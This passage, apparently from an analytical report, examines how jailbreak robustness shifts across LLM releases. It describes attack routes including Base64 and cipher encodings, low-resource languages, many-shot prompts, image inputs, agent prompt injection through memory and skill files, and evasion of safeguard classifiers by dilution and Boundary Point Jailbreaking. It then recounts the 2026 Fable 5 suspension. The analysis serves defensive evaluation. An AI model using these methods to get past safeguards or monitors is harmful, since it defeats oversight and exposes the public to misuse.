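Developers sometimes report a decline in safety themselves. According to TechCrunch's *One of Google's recent Gemini AI models scores worse on safety*, Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 Flash showed that it scored worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash in automated safety tests, by 4.1% on text prompts and 9.6% on image prompts. *Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Raises Safety Concerns in AI Testing*, from the news site AiNews, explains that the text test measures how often the model's answers break Google's content policies.

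A model that breaks a policy more often in an automated test isn't necessarily easier to jailbreak. Google says in its more recent model cards, the short documents it publishes with each model, that the figures don't come from red-teaming, in which people attack the model to find its weaknesses. As the large Qwen models showed, a model's behavior on plain requests and its behavior under attack can move in opposite directions.

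Later Flash models did better on Google's safety tests. Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports a change of −3.1% in text safety from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* reports a further −3.9% from Gemini 3 Flash. The minus signs apparently mean fewer violations, since Google describes each model as safer than the one before. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* card claims another improvement in content safety over 3.5 Flash.

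The later text gains more than offset the 2025 decline if the tests stayed comparable. But each card compares a model only with its predecessor, and Google could have changed the test prompts between cards.

### Why an update might weaken safeguards

Outsiders rarely know what a developer changed, so most of the evidence on causes is indirect.

One possible cause is that developers have to train refusals again when they build on a new base model. They can reuse the old training examples, but the result depends on how much refusal training the new model gets and how well it learns from it.

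Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2 model on about 20,000 extra safety examples, which cut PAIR's success rate from 83% to 14% and TAP's from 84% to 9%. GPTFuzz's fell only from 86% to 56%. A developer who did less safety training on a new model, or did it less well, could easily release one with weaker defenses. The experiment doesn't show whether that happened with any of the versions in the table.

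Later training can also weaken a model's learned refusals, because training for a new skill changes the same weights. The Qwen experiment provides indirect evidence. Safety training cut the model's score on a sentiment test from 84% to 52%. Its scores on two other language tests also fell, although two very low scores rose. If safety training can damage an unrelated skill, training for other skills can presumably damage refusals. Mitra suspected that learning to handle images had weakened Gemma 3's refusals. A direct test would measure a model's refusals just before and just after one stage of training.

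Developers may also loosen refusals on purpose, because refusing harmless questions annoys users. Google reports "unjustified refusals" alongside safety in its model cards. A model that accepts more borderline requests will probably accept more harmful ones too. AiNews describes the Gemini 2.5 Flash results as a sign of tension between following instructions and enforcing policy, but a news site's interpretation is weak evidence of the cause.

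Franco's figures allow a rough check on Fable 5.1, which answered far more of the attacks than Fable 5 did:

success rate = share of attempts answered × share of answers that are harmful

In the tree search, Fable 5 answered about 52% of attempts and Fable 5.1 about 72%. If Fable 5.1 had answered more often but its answers had been harmful no more often than Fable 5's, the success rate would have been

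0.725 × 9.74% ≈ 7.1%

The actual rate rose from 5.0% to 8.75%, so answering more often accounts for a little over half of the increase. For persuasion, the same calculation gives about 0.55%, far below the actual 7.63%. Franco concludes that the decline under persuasion is real, and that the tree-search result is largely due to the model answering more often.

That conclusion may be premature, because the two models didn't answer the same prompts. Under persuasion, Fable 5.1 answered about 1,500 more attempts than Fable 5 and gave 564 more harmful answers. If Fable 5 mainly declined to answer the most dangerous prompts, fewer refusals could explain much of the increase in harmful answers. More than a third of the additional answers would have to be harmful to account for the whole increase. That's a high share, but the published totals don't rule it out.

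The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 may show the same trade-off in reverse. It resisted jailbreaks best of the three versions but was by far the worst at simple classification. On plain sentiment questions it scored 19%, against 87% for the previous version and 74% for the next, and it often ignored the required answer format. Liu and colleagues suspect that new safety systems interfered with other tasks. The model may also have resisted jailbreaks because it followed instructions badly, including those in the jailbreaks. If so, improving its instruction-following would make it easier to jailbreak again.

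### New failures behind a better average

A model can become safer on average and still fail against attacks that its predecessor resisted. These new failures are called negative flips. Suppose a developer runs the same 1,000 attack prompts on an old model and a new one:

| | New model resists | New model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model resisted | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old model failed | 50 | 50 | 100 |
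| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The attack success rate falls from 10% to 8%. The update fixed 50 failures and introduced 30:

change in success rate = (negative flips − fixes) ÷ prompts = (30 − 50) ÷ 1,000 = −2 percentage points

The two success rates alone aren't enough to tell how many negative flips there were. Rates of 10% and 8% are consistent with any number from 0 to 80. With no negative flips, the new model would be at least as safe as the old one on every prompt, while with 80, it would have fixed every old failure but introduced 80 new ones. If the 30 new failures all involved financial fraud, a bank that had tested the old model would be worse off after the update, even though the developer could truthfully call the new model safer.

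The step from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 includes at least some negative flips. Tree-search successes fell from 667 to 393 overall, but rose in three of the ten categories:

| Category | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical and social | 79 | 81 | 2 |
| Information and politics | 29 | 39 | 10 |
| Decisions and advice | 80 | 94 | 14 |

Both models faced the same requests, so at least 26 requests that the older model resisted must have succeeded against the newer one. The real number is probably higher, because fixes and new failures within a category cancel out. Fable 5 was especially weak on misinformation. It failed on 21.7% of those requests across the two methods, the highest rate of the three models.

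Some flips happen by chance, because an attacker model may write a better prompt on one run than on another, and many models don't give the same answer every time. Running the whole test twice on the old model would show how many flips to expect without any update. Only flips beyond that number are evidence that the new model has gained weaknesses.

### When the test conditions change

Small differences in setup can make an unchanged model look much weaker or stronger. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the system prompt, the standing instructions a business gives a model before the user's first message. They use the term "operational state" for the model's condition under those instructions.

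They tested seven open-weight models with three kinds of attack on 50 harmful requests. They developed each jailbreak under the default setup, then reused the exact text with five other system prompts. Each prompt gave the model a different personality, such as conscientious or extraverted, and none mentioned safety. An attack counted as successful if GPT-4 judged that the model had not refused and had answered the request appropriately.

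On a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, one attack succeeded 2% of the time by default and 58% of the time when the system prompt gave the model the conscientious personality. Personalities can also lower the success rate, as one did for a different attack on Llama 3.1, from 54% to 2%. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality raised the success rate above the default. Plain harmful requests failed under all of the system prompts, so the prompts weren't jailbreaks on their own.

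Ordinary role prompts shared online had a similar effect. On a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, jailbreaks succeeded 14% of the time by default. Telling the model to act as a philosophy tutor raised that rate by 50 percentage points, while telling it to act as a performance engineer lowered it by 10. Park and colleagues found that the model's internal state just before it answered varied with the success rate, along a direction related to refusal. They don't claim that this difference causes the change in success rate.

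Two of their seven models, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, are successive versions of about the same size. The verdict on that update depends on the system prompt:

| System prompt | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 88% | 90% |
| Open | 84% | 82% |
| Conscientious | 76% | 86% |
| Extraverted | 80% | 38% |
| Agreeable | 72% | 52% |
| Neurotic | 72% | 72% |

With the default setup, the two versions have practically equal success rates, since each of the 50 requests counts for two percentage points. A tester would report a safety regression with the conscientious prompt, but a success rate cut by more than half with the extraverted one. Some of the lower rates may only mean that the jailbreak text was fitted too closely to the default setup, as the Gemma prompts were to one generation.

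Park and colleagues' models are small and at least two years old, so the effect could be weaker on current commercial models. Developers of commercial models can also change the system prompt or an external filter along with the model, and someone testing the finished product can't easily tell which change made the difference. A successful jailbreak does the same harm either way, but the developer needs to know the cause because restoring a filter or system prompt may take an afternoon, while repairing the model's own refusals means retraining it.

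## What new kinds of attack do new capabilities make possible?

A new model can be open to attacks that were impossible on its predecessor, even if it refuses everything the old model refused. For example, an attacker can hide a request in a code only if the model can read that code, and can plant false memories in a chatbot only if it stores memories. But developers have also blocked some older attacks on their best-defended models, so the number of working attacks doesn't necessarily grow with each release.

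### Why refusal training leaves gaps

Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining, and then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two ways this training leaves room for jailbreaks.

One kind of attack exploits competing objectives. The attacker words a request so that the model can refuse only by disobeying an instruction or breaking off a text in an unlikely place, which the rest of its training discourages. Wei and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests, counting any on-topic answer as a success, even if it was inaccurate. Telling the model to open its answer with an enthusiastic phrase worked on 22% of the requests, while telling it to open with a plain greeting worked on only 6%. Rules against the usual wording of a refusal worked on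 25%, and the same rules reversed worked on none.

The other is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does, so a model learns skills that refusal training doesn't cover. It can then answer a harmful request written in an unusual form, even though it would refuse the same request in plain English.

Both ideas are still hypotheses. Wei and colleagues could not examine how the commercial models they tested were trained, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the causes of these failures as insufficiently understood.

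If they are right, a new release should affect the two kinds of attack differently. Every assistant has to follow instructions, so attacks based on competing objectives should remain promising from one model to the next. Attacks based on mismatched generalization depend on what a particular model can do and what its refusal training covered. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It attributes the success of persuasion and role-play to a general tendency to be helpful, and classes ciphers and rare languages separately, as attacks that exploit the flaws of individual models. This distinction also fits the finding that persona jailbreaks transfer between models far more often than ciphers do.

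### Encodings

Base64 is a standard code for writing any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Wei and colleagues sent the 32 requests in Base64 and asked for the answers in Base64 too. They also tried a popular role-play prompt from a jailbreak-sharing site:

| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base64: harmful answer | 3% | 34% | 38% |
| Base64: unclear or off-topic answer | 91% | 0% | 6% |
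| Role-play: harmful answer | 97% | 75% | 0% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted requests encoded in Base64 only because it couldn't understand them. GPT-4 could, which made it much easier to attack this way, though it was somewhat harder to fool with role-play. When the request was encoded but the answer was not, the attack worked on only 9% of requests with GPT-4. Wei and colleagues think the first words of a readable answer help steer the model toward a refusal.

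They expected more attacks like this as models improved. GPT-4 mostly failed to follow another simple cipher, giving unclear answers 62% of the time, and they suggested that a later GPT might manage it. Models did improve, but developers also worked on the weakness. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) reports that such fixed disguises hardly work any more on either model, and that most of the remaining successes come from attacks that adapt to the model's answers.

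### Rare languages

Translation into a language with little training data had a similar history. Deng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 83.5% of harmful requests in Kiswahili. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, sent 47 requests from the same dataset to seven commercial models from 2024 and 2025 in four African languages, and read the answers themselves. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. These rates are far lower than the 2023 figure, though the comparison is rough because Marx and Dunaiski kept only the requests that Google Translate had handled best.

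Attacks spread over several messages still worked well. Depending on the model, they succeeded 42% to 71% of the time in Kiswahili and 53% to 84% of the time in English. They exploit models' weakness in long conversations, and using a rare language did not make them more effective.

Small open models still lag in refusing harmful requests written in less common languages. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) translated 385 harmful requests into 18 languages and tested three 2024 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 failed to refuse about 8% of requests in widely used languages such as Spanish and Chinese, but over 70% in less common ones, and it refused none in Yoruba. When the researchers changed only the script, spelling Korean requests in Latin letters, Llama failed to refuse 99% of them.

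These figures count every answer that isn't a refusal as a success, a criterion that greatly exaggerated success on the Gemma models. An 8-billion-parameter model's answers in Yoruba may not be very useful. Ifebi and colleagues removed garbled answers but didn't check whether the rest were useful.

They also looked inside the models for the point where refusal breaks down. They treat refusal as a threshold:

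refuse if r · h > τ

Here h is the model's internal state after it reads the request, r is the direction in which that state moves when the model refuses, and τ is the threshold. For all but the rarest languages, an activation probe could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.85. The state contained the information that the request was harmful, but didn't move far enough along r. If that is right, developers only need to connect what such a model already represents about harm in Turkish to its refusals, which should be easier than teaching it to recognize harm in that language. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probe's performance fell nearly to chance in the later stages of processing, so the model may need to learn those languages better first.

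### Long prompts

At the start of 2023, a typical model could take in about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly the length of a long essay. A year later, some could take in a million or more. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) describes an attack that these longer prompts made practical. The attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds their own question at the end. A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt, and in this case it learns to answer harmful questions.

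On Claude 2.0, according to the full paper, *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), five examples never worked and 256 worked consistently. In between, the effect followed a power law:

−log p ≈ C × n^(−α)

where p is the probability of the harmful answer, n is the number of examples, and C and α are constants for a given model and task. Harmless tasks learned from examples follow the same pattern. Larger models often needed fewer examples, probably because they learn better from their prompts. In this case greater capability made the attack stronger as well as possible.

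Anthropic tried training the model to refuse such prompts, but this only raised the number of examples an attacker needed. For example, if α in the formula is 0.5 and the training doubles C, the attacker needs four times as many examples to reach the same probability, or 1,024 instead of 256. At a few hundred tokens each, they would still fit easily into a million-token prompt. To stop the attack permanently, the training would have to bring α close to zero.

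Checking and altering the prompt before it reached the model worked better, cutting the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one case. Anthropic briefed other developers before publishing so they could prepare as well.

Small open models were still vulnerable a year later. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same power law on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. *PANDAS* (2025) reports success rates above 60% on that model using an improved version of the attack with 64 examples, although adding more examples didn't always raise the rate. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) proposes a defense that inserts a single fixed example of safe behavior into the prompt. This needs no retraining, so a developer could try it on a new model on release day.

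### Images, speech and visible reasoning

If a model accepts images, an attacker can send a request as a picture of the words. A text-only filter can't read the picture, and refusal training based mainly on typed requests may not cover it. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) applies both of Wei and colleagues' explanations to models that accept images. Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety score fell more on image prompts than on text prompts, which suggests that safety with one type of input doesn't guarantee safety with another. Speech should raise the same problem, since a text filter can't read a spoken request directly.

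In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study for the nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 jailbreak techniques, including encodings and pictures of text. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together, using requests about cyberattacks and mass-casualty weapons. They called a combination universal if it got specific, usable help on more than 75% of the requests in at least one subject area. None was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, while 231 of the red-teamer's 500 were on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 385 on Grok 4.5. The totals don't show how much the pictures contributed, but the results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that accepting images needn't leave a model open to this kind of attack.

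Before they answer, reasoning models write out intermediate steps that often run to thousands of tokens. Harmful material can appear in those steps even if the final answer is a refusal, so developers have to screen much more text. But Timm and colleagues say that models are generally harder to jailbreak at higher reasoning settings, because the model has more chance to recognize a disguised request and a monitor can also read the reasoning. They chose high settings for that reason and didn't publish a comparison, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

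### Agents

An agent is a model connected to software that lets it act, for instance by running programs, sending messages or editing files. A malicious user can ask an agent to cause harm directly. Outsiders can also attack an agent through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in something the agent will read.

*The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) compares GPT-5.1 in two agent frameworks, OpenAI's own and the independent OpenClaw. It gives two success rates for each type of misuse:

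| Direct misuse of GPT-5.1 | OpenAI's framework | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 50% and 75% | 12.5% and 37.5% |
| Data theft | 43% and 43% | 0% and 29% |
| Deleting sensitive files | 81% and 88% | 75% and 81% |
| Financial fraud | 90% and 100% | 100% and 100% |

The same model was much easier to misuse for data theft in one framework than in the other, but about equally easy to misuse for fraud in both. A rate of 43% looks like three cases out of seven, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, a developer who changes only the software around a model may change how well its safeguards work.

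Some agents also keep files that they reload for every task, such as standing instructions, memories and installed skills. Text planted in one of these files can influence everything the agent does later. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) tested whether attackers could plant lasting instructions there, with 30 cases for each kind of file. On OpenClaw, the success rate ranged from 23% for skill files with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 87% for two kinds of file with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For memory files, it was between 53% and 73% on all four models tested.

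This is prompt injection, so it shows how easily an outsider can corrupt an agent, not how readily the agent helps a malicious owner. But the attack wasn't possible before agents had files to corrupt, and refusal training for chat does little to prepare a model for it. Anthropic had already found Claude Opus 4.6 more willing to assist with misuse through a graphical interface than in conversation. Agent work looks the least well defended of the routes described here.

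### When the monitor can't read what the model reads

Safeguard classifiers are usually smaller than the models they protect, so they may lack some of those models' skills. Wei and colleagues pointed out that a filter that can't decode Base64 can't flag a request written in it. The same applies to requests in a language the filter can't interpret. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a more capable model can be easier to attack if the monitor hasn't improved along with it.

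Long inputs can also defeat a monitor. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid short harmful passages in harmless Wikipedia text and tested 13 open safeguard classifiers on the result. On average, the classifiers caught 76% of harmful samples about 250 words long and 25% of those about 32,000 words long. The best classifier's detection rate fell only from 84% to 69%, while another's fell to zero.

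Dilution caused most of the loss. When Chen and colleagues filled the 32,000 words with copies of the harmful passage, the classifiers still caught 68%. Dilution also made harmful answers harder to detect. Classifiers caught 84% of them when the harmful part made up at least half of the text, and 34% when it made up less than half a percent. Long reasoning can dilute a harmful passage in the same way.

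Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards may have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they call safety-capability parity. Building a monitor of roughly equal ability for each new model would be expensive, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest it may be unnecessary. Their classifiers could recognize most of the harmful passages when these appeared alone, and checking long texts in pieces improved detection considerably without retraining. A developer could likewise decode or translate a message before passing it to a simpler monitor.

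Checking pieces separately still won't catch a request whose parts look harmless until someone puts them together, and developers can only decode the codes they think of. Commercial monitors seem better than open ones. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) studies 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models and notes that most of the jailbreaks don't get past the classifiers Anthropic currently uses.

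### Do attack routes only add up?

Wei and colleagues expected the number of possible attacks to multiply as models gained skills, because attackers can combine techniques. Their results supported this. Their best combination, which included several of the techniques above, worked on 94% of the requests with GPT-4, while none of those techniques worked on more than 38% alone. Timm and colleagues' 67 techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, even if each combination includes at most one encoding, translation or picture. *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks* (2026) found that several open models often answered requests they had previously refused when an attacker mixed in a few harmless tasks.

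But the number of combinations an attacker could try is a poor guide to how many will work. In 2023 tests, Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, and translation and fixed encodings have since become much less effective against many commercial models. Blocking one type of attack can also block harmless requests, though, and Claude v1.3 refused one when it was phrased as role-play. Other attacks also remained effective, with at least one working for each of the 32 harmful requests.

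Greater capability may help to prevent an attack that it first made possible. GPT-3.5 couldn't read Base64, while GPT-4 could read it but often didn't refuse harmful requests written in it. A model that reads Base64 as easily as English could recognize such requests and refuse them, if its developer has extended refusal training that far. Models would then be most vulnerable just after they acquire a skill. This reading of the history is plausible, but nobody has tested it by following one skill through successive versions of a model.

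More capable models aren't automatically harder to jailbreak. *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks* found that larger models in the Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families were not consistently more robust, and differences in later training seemed to matter more than size. AISI also found little correlation between capability and robustness. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), jailbreaks succeeded 45% of the time on DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and hardly ever on the Claude models.

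### What needs testing again

A developer needs new tests when a model can take in a new kind of material or act in a new way, such as through images, speech, much longer prompts, tools or lasting memory. Good results from chat tests don't cover these capabilities. Timm and colleagues, for example, found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but they didn't test either model as an agent or use attacks that adapt to the model's answers. The monitor needs the same tests as the model, even when the developer has upgraded only the model. Tests of agents should use the framework that customers will use.

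New languages and codes are harder to notice because a model can learn them in pretraining without anyone intending it. Testing for them is easy, however, since a developer can automatically convert an existing set of harmful requests. The test is only reliable if the conversion is good. In Marx and Dunaiski's tests, models looked safer in languages where the machine translation was poor, and the average attack success rate rose from 60% to 76% when people fluent in the language improved the prompts and continued the conversation.

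For attacks based on competing objectives, such as persuasion and role-play, developers can keep their old list of techniques but not their old results.

If a new model knows more about, say, chemistry but takes the same inputs and has the same tools as before, earlier work on attack routes is still a good guide to how people will try to jailbreak it, though a much poorer one to how much harm they could do if they succeed.

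## What changes when a new model is more dangerous to misuse?

A developer that replaces a model with a more dangerous one has to strengthen its safeguards just to keep the risk to the public where it was. Suppose people make 1,000 serious attempts to misuse the old model, 2% of them succeed, and each success does one unit of harm. On the new model 2% still succeed, but each success does three units:

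old model: 1,000 × 0.02 × 1 = 20

new model: 1,000 × 0.02 × 3 = 60

The defense is as strong as before, so the attack success rate measured in a test would be the same. To bring the harm back down to 20, the developer would have to cut that rate to about 0.67%, which means stopping two thirds of the attacks that used to get through.

The number of attempts will probably rise too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the hacking skills of the company's strongest model as uniquely attractive to malicious users. If attempts also doubled, the total would be 120.

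The harm from each successful jailbreak depends partly on what the model can do and partly on how much of that ability remains afterward, and both have been rising.

### The shrinking jailbreak tax

Some jailbreaks make a model worse at the task. If an attacker has to hide a question in a cipher and wrap it in pages of instructions, the model may misread the question or make mistakes in the answer. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. It gave defenders some protection they didn't have to build, because an attacker who got past the safeguards might still get bad advice.

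In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic measured the tax on five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Most of their 28 jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had been attacking real safeguards, and 19 of the 28 used ciphers. The models answered multiple-choice questions from five science benchmarks, mainly in biology, with and without each jailbreak. The researchers tried ten ways of prompting for the answer and kept the best score for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker would. They measured the loss as a share of the normal score:

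loss = (score without jailbreak − score with jailbreak) ÷ score without jailbreak

On average, jailbreaking reduced Haiku 4.5's performance by 33.1% and Opus 4.6's by 7.7%, or 20.4 and 7.1 percentage points of accuracy. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 beat an ordinary Sonnet 4.5 on all five benchmarks and came within a few points of an ordinary Opus 4.5 on four of them. So for this kind of question, an attacker who jailbreaks the newest model gets roughly the performance of the previous version.

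Much of the difference comes from the ability to read ciphers. Zhu and colleagues checked transcripts from three of the models and found that Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. Haiku often failed before it started on the question, much as GPT-3.5 did with Base64. Role-play and similar tricks also lowered Haiku's performance considerably, but they lowered every larger model's by less than 10%.

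The 7.7% for Opus 4.6 comes from runs at maximum reasoning effort, which the researchers added because Opus scored well below its published results in the standard setup. They didn't do the same for the other four models, so the comparison slightly favors Opus, and some of the gap between Haiku and Opus is due to extra reasoning. An attacker can also turn the effort up, so the 7.7% is still the relevant figure for judging the risk from Opus 4.6.

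Jailbreaks still lower performance on harder tasks. Across all the models, they reduced scores by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that need several steps of reasoning, and by 12.0% on a biology test that mostly checks recall. In a preliminary trial on an agent task, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by 40%. A serious attacker would most want help with long, multi-step work, which multiple-choice questions only loosely represent. The results are much stronger evidence that jailbroken models keep their knowledge than that they can still carry out a whole project.

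The best attacks, however, barely reduce the model's performance. Boundary Point Jailbreaking is an automated attack that searches for text to place in front of a request so that a safeguard classifier no longer flags it. The request itself stays in plain language, so the model doesn't have to decode it. This attack reduced Opus 4.6's performance by about 2%, and it got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past Anthropic's classifier on the three models that had one. Complex ciphers also got past the classifier fairly often, but they reduced the model's performance by about a third. Making the automated attack better at evasion didn't make the answers worse, so defenders can't expect stronger attacks to produce less useful answers.

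Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop counting on the tax in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. That seems right, because nobody designed the tax as a safeguard, and it shrinks as models improve even if the developer changes nothing else. As jailbroken models give better answers, attack success rates that count every non-refusal as a success should also exaggerate the danger less.

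### When a subject becomes dangerous enough to protect

Developers test each new model for dangerous skills and add safeguards in any field where it crosses a set threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such levels. A model is High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open up new ones. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a High model, and requires them during development too if the model is Critical. Anthropic has used a numbered scale of AI Safety Levels for the same purpose, with its stronger protections against misuse starting at level 3.

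OpenAI first treated a product as High in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, because of concerns about biological and chemical weapons. At Anthropic, the three strongest models in the jailbreak tax study were at level 3 and had a biology classifier, while Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 had none. An attacker who wanted help with biology could therefore face a kind of defense on Sonnet 4.5 that Sonnet 4 lacked.

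Computer security came next, where misuse is harder to police because defenders need most of the same skills as attackers. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, sets out what its member companies broadly agree on about cyber thresholds and how to test for them. It adds that a company has to weigh how much its model helps defenders.

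Little of the work on biology can be reused directly for a new field. Someone has to decide what the rules are, collect examples on both sides of each line, and train classifiers to tell them apart. Anthropic published its rules for Fable 5's cyber classifiers in July 2026:

| Type of request | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
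| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block, until Anthropic can restrict access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, studying malware | Allow |

This list leaves out online fraud, cheating in games and theft from crypto wallets. Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of these and doesn't regard others as harmful.

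A classifier often can't distinguish requests in the second row from legitimate work by reading them. A security tester hired by a bank and a criminal attacking it may ask for the same thing, but only the tester has permission. Preventing cyber misuse therefore depends partly on checking who the customer is, which a better classifier can't do.

One of the limits on Fable 5 also depends on what other companies' models can do. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find, but to let it find the rest, since defenders benefit from fixing them. When another company releases a better model, some flaws that were blocked become allowed. Anthropic then has to revise its rules, and possibly its training data, even though Fable 5 hasn't changed.

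### Safety margins and false alarms

A classifier can't be certain about every request, so its developer has to choose how much doubt to tolerate. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the harm done by answering a harmful request, and C the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C ÷ (C + H)

If H is 99 times C, the developer should block any request with at least a 1% chance of being harmful. If a new model triples H, the cutoff falls to about 0.34%. So a developer with a more dangerous model should block many more borderline requests, even if the classifier's accuracy hasn't changed.

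Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless and calls them a safety margin. It says this margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and that it knew users would find the extra refusals frustrating.

Because harmful requests are rare, a wider margin can block many more additional harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 requests about computer security are harmful. A wider margin raises the number caught from 90 to 99, but it also raises the share of harmless requests blocked from 1% to 5%. The classifier then blocks nine more harmful requests and about 4,000 more harmless ones. (These numbers are invented; Anthropic's post gives no false-alarm rates.) The wider margin is probably worth it if answering each of those nine requests could have helped someone shut down a hospital, but probably not if the model is weaker and could only have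 repeated what any search engine finds.

The margin also means that some jailbreaks are nearly harmless, even though the classifier has failed. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it only gets answers to requests inside the margin, and distinguishes these from narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one dangerous behavior, and from universal ones. It's awkward that the same company sets the margin and decides which jailbreaks fall inside it.

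### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic and the US government disagreed about such a case in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on defensive security. Both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. A jailbreak that fully bypassed Fable 5's safeguards would therefore have given the public the abilities that Anthropic had reserved for its partners.

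Researchers at Amazon then reported finding a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With their method, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of the report, the government placed both models under export controls on June 12. Export controls are rules on who may receive a sensitive technology, and this order barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

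The administration gave national security as its reason, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models and use them for attacks. Bove also cites a Politico report that officials had asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted.

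Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor. It tested other models on the same tasks and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. In Anthropic's view, the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do routine defensive work that its safeguards blocked only as a precaution.

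If those tests are accurate, the answers in the report gave an attacker nothing new. The tests are weaker evidence about what else the jailbreak could have unlocked. A jailbreak that produces an easy flaw might also produce a hard one, and ruling that out requires trying it on harder problems. Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos 5, but its post doesn't describe how it checked.

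Anthropic still trained a new classifier to target the reported behavior. It says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need. That figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles a reworked version. The new classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging.

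Fable 5 redirects blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. This changes both the chance that an attack succeeds and the harm it could do. In Franco's tests, attacks on cyber topics worked far more often on Opus 4.8 than on Fable 5, so an attacker whose request is redirected may have a better chance of getting an answer. But that answer would come from a model that is worse at hacking.

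The government allowed Mythos 5 back first, approving access on June 26 for a set of American organizations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to make sure Fable 5 was in "alignment" with American interests, but he didn't say whether the original fear had been justified.

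Some coverage made Anthropic's account look more independently supported than it is. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, described the new safeguards as "extraordinarily strong." The phrase comes from Anthropic's post, which says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agree with that description. CAISI may well agree, but this is Anthropic's own summary of a test it passed. If the summary is right, the government's testers also thought highly of the safeguards that the Amazon researchers had got around.

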